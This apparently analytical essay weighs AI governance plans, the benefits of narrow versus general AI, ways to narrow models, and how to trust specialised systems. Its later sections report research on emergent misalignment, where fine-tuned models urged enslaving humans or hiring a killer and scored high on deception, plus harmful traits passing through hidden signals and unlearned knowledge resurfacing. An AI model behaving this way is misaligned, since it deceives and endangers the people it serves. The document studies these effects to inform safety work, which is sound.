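These plans differ most over AI that can do what human experts do, across all fields and mostly by itself. Aguirre accepts general systems at human level if people stay closely involved in what those systems do, but he wants nobody to build full AGI. "We don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses," he writes, because millions of talented people already exist and AI can help them. Alexander describes the heart of Plan A as a "country of geniuses in a data center", so the plan depends on the kind of workforce Aguirre would forbid.

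Supporters of Plan A have two main arguments for going that far. Alexander argues that AI at the level of top humans would still be similar enough to current AI for today's imperfect alignment methods to mostly work, and that people could contain it if those methods failed. He doesn't think either would be true of superintelligence. Kokotajlo adds that the pause would achieve nothing without AIs this capable to do the research. If only humans did it, he thinks even a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

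Those numbers also show a weakness in the argument, because "human level" describes only a single copy. Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against a decade of work by tens of thousands of experts. At 100 times human speed, 50,000 expert-level copies could put in that much work in about five weeks. If they coordinated as well as human experts do, together they would come close to that definition of superintelligence during a pause meant to stop short of it. The AI Futures Project calls the stopping point "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which also suggests something above human level.

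A pause at that level would also leave little room for error. In the authors' scenario of an unrestrained race, developers reach top-expert-dominating AI in late 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. If a treaty collapsed during the pause, the world could be only months from superintelligence. Plan A tries to reduce this danger by providing for the destruction of data centres built after the deal. Under Aguirre's limits, developers who broke the rules would be further from superintelligence, so other countries would have more time to notice and respond.

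Stopping earlier has its own drawback, however. Plan A also describes a "Plan S", an indefinite halt to frontier development that resembles MIRI's proposal. Hamamoto reports that the team is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might even be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a complete halt to collapse within a decade or so, and researchers would have made less progress on alignment by then with only weaker AI to study and work with. The choice therefore depends largely on how long an agreement would last and how hard alignment is for people to solve without expert-level AI. People and narrow tools might have enough time in a 40-year halt, but probably not in a ten-year one.

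## How much of the benefit could be had without superintelligence?

Aguirre promises that tools can provide almost everything people want, and Suleyman expects nearly all the benefits from specialised systems. Neither defines the total benefit, which could mean lives saved, economic output, scientific discoveries, or how soon any of these arrive. Suppose narrow tools lead to a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2060, while superintelligence would have led to one in 2035. People eventually cure the same diseases either way, but everyone who dies of Alzheimer's in those 25 years misses the benefit completely. The delay might hardly affect economic output, because most patients have already retired.

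In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says people "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without superintelligence. This claim is easiest to defend about which cures would eventually be found and hardest to defend about how quickly the benefits would arrive.

The answer also depends on where the limit is set. The general agents of late 2026 are not superintelligent, so their achievements are part of what people can have without superintelligence. But some of them are already in Aguirre's danger zone, so their results support a plan that stops at expert-level AI, such as Plan A, much more than one that stops at tools.

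### Narrow systems: proteins, drugs and storms

AlphaFold is the usual example of a narrow system that changed a science. Google DeepMind released the program for free, along with a database of 200 million predicted protein structures. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, and linked AlphaFold 2 directly or indirectly to 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the same analysis suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. Clinical articles are also twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical work in the field.

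*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a finding that seems to conflict with this. Researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight in July 2021, yet the overall rate at which laboratories determine structures by experiment has hardly changed. Both findings could be true. Innovation Growth Lab measured an association, and the scientists who took up AlphaFold may already have been unusually productive. A good prediction can also make an experiment unnecessary, so an unchanged rate of experiments isn't a failure. Still, a huge improvement in predicting structures did not visibly speed up the work of determining them by experiment.

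Even with good predictions, developing a treatment takes a long time. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs medicines with AlphaFold's successors. In July 2025 its president told *Fortune* that the company was preparing for its first human trials (Nolan, 2025). It had originally aimed to start them by the end of 2025, but it was still preparing in April 2026, and AgentScout (2026) gave the new target as the end of 2026.

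Other companies are further along. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of such drugs passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of roughly 40% to 65%. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40% succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. At the middle of each range, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered candidates would get through both phases, compared with 21 of every 100 other drugs. That would be a real gain, but the estimate rests on a small number of drugs, and the gain comes more from better molecules than from a better understanding of disease.

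Rentosertib, an experimental drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is among the most advanced candidates discovered with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so larger trials will have to confirm the benefit. As of February 2026, US regulators had not approved any drug discovered with AI.

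Weather forecasting is the best case for narrow systems so far. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. In a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run it 1,000 times for each storm to estimate how likely rare, dangerous outcomes are. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the model was predicting storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

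Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle that October, while conventional models had it heading to Louisiana. But the model was less accurate than the center's blend of several models at predicting the storm's strength. Forecasters also don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong, and they still decide what to tell the public.

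Storm forecasting suits a narrow system unusually well. A model can learn from decades of records, each storm reveals its errors within days, and forecasters were already used to comparing models. They also needed better predictions. Google DeepMind has measured the extra day of warning but not how many lives it saves, which depends on whether people can get out of the way.

### General systems: proofs and an enzyme

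General systems have had their most striking successes in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four.

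These results show that AI short of superintelligence can make major discoveries. They are weaker evidence of how quickly discoveries will help people. Mathematics is almost entirely thinking, and a computer can check the answer without anyone having to grow cells, recruit patients or build a factory.

Biology gives more reason for caution, because a discovery there could be a long way from a treatment. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. A biologist told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. In early October nobody yet knew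 what the new system does. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in the 1980s and took about 25 years to turn it into a tool.

### How much does one faster step help?

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with five years spent finding a target and designing a molecule and five on trials. An AI system that works 1,000 times as fast as people could do the first half in less than two days. The trials would still take five years, so the drug would be developed only twice as fast.

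More generally, suppose a share s of the work gets A times faster and every step remains necessary. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of 1/(s/A + 1 − s). The table shows this factor for a few values of s and A.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if A = 10 | Overall gain if A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

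If AI speeds up half the work, making that half a hundred times faster again adds almost nothing. Extending AI to the remaining steps helps much more. This is the main economic argument for generality, because a general agent can take on whichever step is now the slowest.

The calculation changes when benefits come from separate domains and add up. A better hurricane forecast saves lives whether or not anyone cures Alzheimer's disease. If narrow tools fully succeeded in five of ten independent domains with equal benefits, people would have half of the total benefit. By contrast, speeding up half of a single chain of tasks by a factor of 1,000 makes the whole chain only about twice as fast, while speeding up all of it would make it 1,000 times as fast.

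Domains such as weather, medicine and energy are largely separate, but developing a medicine involves a chain of tasks. Narrow systems can therefore deliver a lot where the main thing lacking is a prediction or a design, and much less where that is only one of many steps.

### Do the largest benefits need general AI?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks people who treat AI in biology as a way of analysing data are missing most of its potential. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a virtual biologist that does everything a human biologist does, including choosing questions, designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods of measurement. He expects such systems to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten.

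By the formula above, that roughly tenfold speed-up would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, however fast AI itself became, which helps explain why Amodei wants a system that does the whole job. Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A drug with a large, obvious effect needs less testing, and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year. If that is right, more intelligence at the design stage could also shorten the trials. The results so far don't support this, since AI-discovered drugs have done no better than others in Phase II, but those drugs came from much weaker systems than the one Amodei describes.

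Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, make a different argument for generality in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They point out that research and development accounts for only a modest part of past productivity growth. Much of the rest comes from more equipment, better management and the spread of existing methods. They also think an AI system able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too. If they are right, a world with excellent scientific AI tools but no general AI workers would miss most of the economic gain.

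Aguirre would count some of that gain as a loss. In Keep The Future Human, he expects tools to displace a great many workers over a period of years even without AGI, and he wants governments to respond with universal basic assets or income. He argues that closing off AGI would at least mean that AI agents completely replace far fewer jobs. As a response to Amodei, Aguirre's case for giving tools to existing scientists is convincing where they lack a particular instrument, but less so where progress depends on how many people are available to design, run and interpret experiments, because someone still has to use the instrument.

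Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI and its effects on society, make a better case for tools in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that how quickly AI's benefits spread depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they still held this view, although they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, the benefits of superintelligence would also depend on how fast hospitals, regulators and power companies changed, and people would lose less by stopping at weaker systems.

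But adoption can be fast. The National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in 2025, and by the end of that season it was one of the best models the forecasters had. They could check its forecasts against real storms within days and ignore it if it failed, which hospitals can't do with a treatment.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) also expects large changes before AGI, partly because technology rarely advances in big jumps. It suggests that early AI tools could improve how people forecast, make decisions and coordinate, which would help them handle more powerful systems later. This benefit matters most if narrow systems are a step toward those more powerful ones. It is also harder to measure than the accuracy of a storm-track forecast, and the same tools could mislead the people who rely on them.

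### Partial automation and the whole economy

Economists have applied the idea of a slowest step to whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit what the others can contribute. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is one half and workers stay in their existing tasks, the model gives exactly the formula above. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the effect stronger.

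They then suppose that machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP. GDP rises by only 18% if the elasticity is 0.3, but more than triples if it is 0.75. The answer therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to estimate for tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

Their study of the past supports wide coverage. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, American businesses would have lost about 87% of their productivity growth since then. The estimate is rough, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. Still, it suggests that a fixed list of permitted uses for AI would sacrifice a lot of growth over time. It doesn't rule out narrow systems, because developers could keep building new ones for new tasks, as Drexler proposed.

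Human control is a harder case because it deliberately reserves some tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines never take over 3% of tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in that economy is indistinguishable from growth under full automation for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. No real economy could reach infinite income, but the comparison shows that keeping people in charge of essential decisions reduces income hardly at all for decades in the slow case, and a great deal by mid-century in the fast one.

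History suggests that the economic benefits of AI will arrive slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that average American income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Desktop computing power has grown about 100 million times since the early 1970s without changing that rate. However, none of those technologies could take over most kinds of thinking at once, so they may be a poor guide to general AI.

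In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on automation coming earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links. For someone who expects such rapid growth, limiting general AI would mean giving up an enormous amount of output.

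Conversable Economist points out, however, that AI research might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on economic growth. That possibility makes delay much harder to defend.

### What would waiting cost?

Aguirre is willing to wait because people could still build superintelligence later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

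Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

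Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant to a proposal to wait than the 97% figure, which has little bearing on it. In his models, each year of delay leads to more deaths but also gives researchers time to reduce the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have an AGI-level system to study. For many of the models' settings, he therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. This is closer to Plan A than to Aguirre's plan, although Plan A would take longer over both steps.

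Plan A does quite well by Bostrom's own method. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% in a race. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years of life left, which implies a 2.5% risk of death each year, so about 78% of people would live through a ten-year delay. Each person's chance of reaching a safe superintelligence would then be about 56% (0.78 × 0.72), more than twice the chance in a race. The delay would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25% to only 33%, so Lifland's guesses could be far off without changing the conclusion.

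A constant 2.5% annual death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Over ten years that would be about 620 million people, or roughly 7.5%, which is an enormous loss but far less than the 22% that the constant rate implies. Aguirre's claim that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the rewards is fair for a delay of a few years, but much weaker for the 40 years or more that enhancing human intelligence might require.

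Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who are already alive. If future generations count as well, extinction is a far greater loss and a short delay matters relatively little. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper is less extreme than that because it recommends a pause, but its argument depends heavily on whose interests it counts.

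Narrow medical tools could make waiting for superintelligence less risky. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without full use of AGI. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. AI-designed drugs have progressed slowly, which supports his doubt.

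Specialised AI could also make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains why harm might arrive before the benefits. A large gain in output requires AI to strengthen nearly every weak link, but an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system or the security of a virology laboratory.

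## Can a strong narrow system be built without a general one?

Narrow systems can deliver benefits only if developers can build strong ones, and in many fields the strongest system today is a general one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note that the best models at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Tegmark raises this difficulty even though he campaigns for narrow AI tools. If building a strong narrow system always requires a strong general one, people who want only tools would still have to build the general system first.

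### How specialists compare with general models

OpenAI used to offer a separate coding model, but in March 2026 it merged that model's abilities into its general-purpose models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Developers have trained specialised provers to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On standard competition problems, provers usually beat general models. *Construction-Verification* (2026) found the reverse in applied mathematics. Two well-known provers each solved about 1% of the problems on a single attempt and 4% in 16 attempts. General models consistently did better, though almost every model failed on the harder problems. The paper attributes the provers' weaker results to specialisation itself, which it says made them lose general skills needed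 for problems with several stages.

In medicine, two studies from mid-2026 contradict each other. In *Nature Medicine*, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models with two tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the best general model scored 88% on realistic healthcare scenarios, while the two tools scored 61% to 63%. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 doctors to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence beat all three general models in that test, and on accuracy its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by about 25 percentage points.

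Both studies have weaknesses. The *Nature Medicine* study used 12 graders from one institution, and the journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer of the first draft saw "fundamental flaws" in its design. In the other study, the company behind OpenEvidence ran the survey and drew most of the questions from its own users. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. But both clinical tools use large language models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. So even a clear win for OpenEvidence would show only that a specialised product can be better, not that developers could reach the same level with medical data alone.

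The same is true of MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that it outperformed much larger general models on medical images while losing only a little of its general ability, so it is a good specialist but not a narrow system. *PsychiatryBench* found that MedGemma was better than nearly all general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 82% on planning treatment, against 96% for the best general models. Most medical models do worse than their general counterparts, according to *BRIDGE* (2025), partly because their developers started from general models that are now out of date.

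Small specialized models do best on narrow tasks. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It sorted them better than a general model with 7 billion parameters, though the general model had not been trained on that hospital's data.

The clearest exceptions to the dominance of general systems are AlphaFold and weather models, which learn from huge collections of structured scientific data and don't need to understand ordinary language. Michaud and colleagues add self-driving cars, since a car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But this exception is becoming less clear, because Waymo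 now uses general models to build a system that can only drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains large models and compresses what they learn into smaller ones that run in the car. One part of its central model draws on the world knowledge of Gemini, Google's general model. Waymo (2026) also built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that generates 3D environments.

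### Why broad training can help

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea that general models may succeed partly because some skills are hard to learn without learning simpler ones first. They used an artificial task in which a network receives 64 random binary digits and must predict whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which digits matter.

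Each of four simple tasks is to determine whether its own set of four digits contains an odd or even number of ones. A composite task is to determine the same for all 16 digits. A few extra digits at the start of each example indicate which task applies. The composite answer follows from the simple ones. For example, if the four sets contain an odd, even, odd and odd number of ones, the total is odd.

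The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The number of possible combinations helps explain the difference. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and someone who knows 15 of the 16 digits still can't predict the answer better than chance. A network that has already learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. Networks with two internal layers, which could solve the simple tasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next, learned faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single internal layer also learned the composite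 task from the mixed examples, so combining the answers in a second layer can't be the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show such strong effects. The result is also limited evidence that specialists need general training, because the extra training that helped consisted entirely of parts of the target skill. If developers knew every simpler skill that a specialist needed, they could teach those and leave out the rest. Those skills are obvious for a task about odd and even numbers, but nobody has a complete list for diagnosing patients or designing experiments. Training on almost everything lets developers include the necessary skills without identifying them.

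### Can developers cut a specialist out of a general model?

Michaud and colleagues found that skills in a network often don't have their own separate neurons, the small units that make up the network, so developers often can't just keep the neurons for the skills they want and delete the rest. They trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then pruned, or removed, the neurons that contributed least to one of them. Pruning quickly damaged the skill they wanted to keep, though a little more training repaired it. In many networks, a little training could also recover part of the skill they wanted to remove, because the two skills were entangled. The degree of entanglement varied a lot with the random numbers each network started from.

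They had more success when, before pruning, they trained each network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero unless the skill needed them. They could then prune more heavily, and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

The results for a real language model are less clear. The researchers pruned a general model with about a billion parameters and retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch. But after retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate set of "Python neurons". The researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so it's unclear whether the models were narrower or only smaller.

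Michaud and colleagues trace the problem to an open question about what general ability is. A general model may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks, in which case developers could, in principle, copy the relevant ones into a specialist and lose nothing. But if the model's ability comes from a single method of thinking, an equally strong specialist might need that whole method, and would then have much of the model's generality.

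### What each method leaves behind

Pruning is one of four main ways to narrow a model.

| Method | What developers do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove a subject from the training data, then train a new model | Competence in everything else, and the ability to use facts that someone supplies |
| Distillation | Train a small model to imitate a large one | Unwanted traits of the large model |
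| Pruning | Delete parts of a trained model and retrain the rest | Skills that share the surviving parts |
| Unlearning | Train an existing model to stop showing certain knowledge | The knowledge itself, in a form that ordinary tests miss |

Data filtering is the best-supported way to remove knowledge from a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The models did poorly on questions about the missing subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on that subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large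 amount, and that their models were small and not competitive with others of their size.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can learn without any specialised knowledge. A filtered model is still general outside the filtered topics, so filtering helps against misuse but does little to limit a system's range. To make a narrow system this way, developers would have to filter out nearly everything, and the model might then lack the simpler skills its specialty depends on.

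Unlearning is cheaper because developers can start with a finished model, but the knowledge they remove often comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) further trained 11 versions of one model after unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose again by 27 and 30 percentage points with two methods that had left general behaviour mostly intact. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes from earlier tests that existing methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

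Newer unlearning methods are better, but the removed knowledge can still return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a technique that reduces how much returns, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored far above its rivals in one test of forgetting, but its results still got worse after further training. A company can prevent outsiders from retraining a model by keeping it on its own computers, but not once it has released the model for download. The company would also need to repeat its tests after every update.

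Distillation may not avoid these problems, even though the small model starts fresh and sees only the examples that developers choose, because it can pick up more than those examples appear to contain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a model whose training had made it broadly harmful and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become harmful, so checking the examples by eye would not be enough. The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point, so developers can reduce the risk by starting the small model from a different one.

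### When narrow training changes a whole model

Developers make most specialised products by a cheaper process than any of these. They fine-tune a general model, which means training it a little more on examples of the task they want. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task.

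"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a killer.

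The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge how harmful the answers were. They counted 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original model. When they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough on their own to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, because a model that learns to harm unsuspecting users in one setting may learn to act like someone who would harm them in others. They also cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside such models, which fine-tuning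 strengthens and unrelated questions then activate. They caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Later studies suggest that the effect is real but uneven. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle. Differences in answer length explained most of the models' apparently rapid recovery after a few good examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

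*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. It measures changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least. Model size made no clear difference, and the two newest models changed least. One of those two may have changed little only because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched. The other averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception, which a single overall score would have hidden.

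So giving a model a narrow task does not make it a narrow system. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its general abilities, as MedGemma did, and training on one subject can change how it behaves in others. This removes much of the safety advantage that Aguirre sees in narrow systems, because people can no longer predict the system's scope from its task. Ordinary medical or legal training may well cause no such harm, since the experiments used deliberately bad or wrong data. But a developer who accidentally includes bad examples can't assume the damage will stay within the specialty.

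### If specialists have to come from general models

Developers can already build some narrow systems directly, mainly where they have plenty of structured data and the task is prediction. This makes Yudkowsky's possible exception for AI trained only on biology look more feasible. Such an AI could be another AlphaFold, but probably not Amodei's virtual biologist, which would have to read papers and explain its results.

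For work that requires language and broad judgement, the best specialist systems are now built from general models, so someone has to build and keep the general model. Aguirre's scheme could permit this as long as the company that held the model didn't turn it into an agent. Regulators would learn little about that danger by inspecting a specialist system in use, such as a medical tool in a hospital. They would also need to control who could use the general model and make sure nobody stole it.

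Needing a general model to build a narrow one is a smaller problem for people who see narrow systems as a step towards stronger AI. Plan A, for example, involves powerful general systems anyway, and developers could use them to make specialists. The problem is more serious for people who want to stop at narrow tools. They could make specialists from existing general models, and MedGemma's results on medical images show that such a specialist can beat much larger models in its field. But if the tasks these specialists can't do well require a stronger general model, demand for better specialists will be a reason to build that model.

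## What would it take to trust one specialised system?

After developers have built a specialised system, someone has to decide whether to rely on it. For example, the software that controls an insulin pump is reliable if it gives the right dose nearly every time. It is confined if it only sets doses, even when it receives strange inputs or someone tampers with it. Its developer and operator are accountable if, when a dose harms a patient, people can find out why and who has to answer for it.

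A system can deserve one of these kinds of trust without deserving the others. For example, a pump that can only set doses may still set them badly, and a general agent could run the pump well for years while remaining able to do many other things.

### Why a bounded task helps

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses policing to explain the advantages of a bounded task. The developers of a face-matching program know in advance what a right answer is, because two photographs either show the same person or don't. They can count the program's errors, compare error rates across ethnic groups, and vary the inputs to see what influenced a match. One police force's results are useful to another, since the task is the same. The program returns only a score, so it is clear that the officer who acts on it made the decision.

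A general model that summarises witness statements is much harder to assess. A summary can omit an important detail even if every sentence in it is true, and there is no agreed way to score such omissions. An officer who wants to check a summary properly has to read the statements, which is the work the software was meant to save. The model can explain its summary, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the summary.

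Relins and Birks recommend that police use a narrow tool wherever a suitable one is feasible, and document their reasons when they use a general model instead. They also want police to pause operational use of general models until researchers know how to evaluate them for specific policing tasks. They cite several narrow tools that produced unfair results, and don't claim that such tools are inherently safe. But researchers could demonstrate the unfairness by comparing error rates.

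In their view, any system with a general model at one of its steps counts as general, however narrow the product looks. That would include most of the specialised systems that developers now make from general models. This rule seems too strict for judging reliability. A hospital that uses a general model to sort patients' messages into ten categories can count its mistakes just as it would for a small specialised model. The rule makes more sense for confinement, because the general model keeps its other abilities. An instruction hidden in a message might turn it to a different task, and counting errors on ordinary messages wouldn't reveal that risk.

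### A number and a reason to believe it

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre wants a guarantee in the form of a failure probability with a reason to believe it. He compares this to practice in other safety-critical fields, where engineers calculate and publish figures such as the average time between failures.

Aviation regulators expect each kind of failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Each figure refers to a particular event and amount of use, so a guarantee for an AI system would have to specify both.

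The simplest evidence for a claimed failure rate is that the system has run for a long time without failing. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For small p, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, people can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same rule works if n counts hours of operation instead of trials.

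| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

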